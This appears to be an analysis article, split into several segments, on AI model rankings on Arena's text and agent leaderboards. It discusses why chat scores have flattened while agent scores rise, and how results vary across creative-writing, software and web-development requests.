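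Anthropic's models follow a similar pattern. Their text scores show no progress since February, but Fable 5.2 is first on Arena's agent leaderboard with a net improvement of 27.4%, compared with 19.1% for Opus 5.5. That leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, ranks models by signs of success or failure in real tasks, such as whether the user downloads the result, expresses disapproval or has to try again.

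Text scores had not reached a ceiling. Google's Argon and Carbon raised the record by 21 points in the autumn, so voters could still recognize a better answer. Google did not have to give up agent work to do this, since Gemini 4 Neon is third on both the text and agent leaderboards. At most, working on agents makes improving chat answers a lower priority.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the scores show where models improved but not what their developers were trying to improve. A company could have worked hard on chat without success. Still, the explanation accounts for the reversals between leaderboards, which random voting can't. Random voting probably adds to the flattening by reducing how much any improvement in chat answers raises the score.

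Scores also depend on the type of request. On Arena's creative-writing requests, Fable 5.2 is first with 1525, 7 points ahead of Carbon instead of 24 behind. On requests about software and IT, the top two models are 1 point apart, at 1549 and 1548, according to Arena. The best models' scores differ more in web development, where voters see the finished product, than on programming requests where voters only read the answers.

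Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 on expert requests would help separate the two explanations. If Fable 5.2 scored clearly higher, that would mean its answers had improved in ways that ordinary requests don't reveal. If the two models scored about the same on expert requests too, the improvement would be mainly in work that a chat answer doesn't show.
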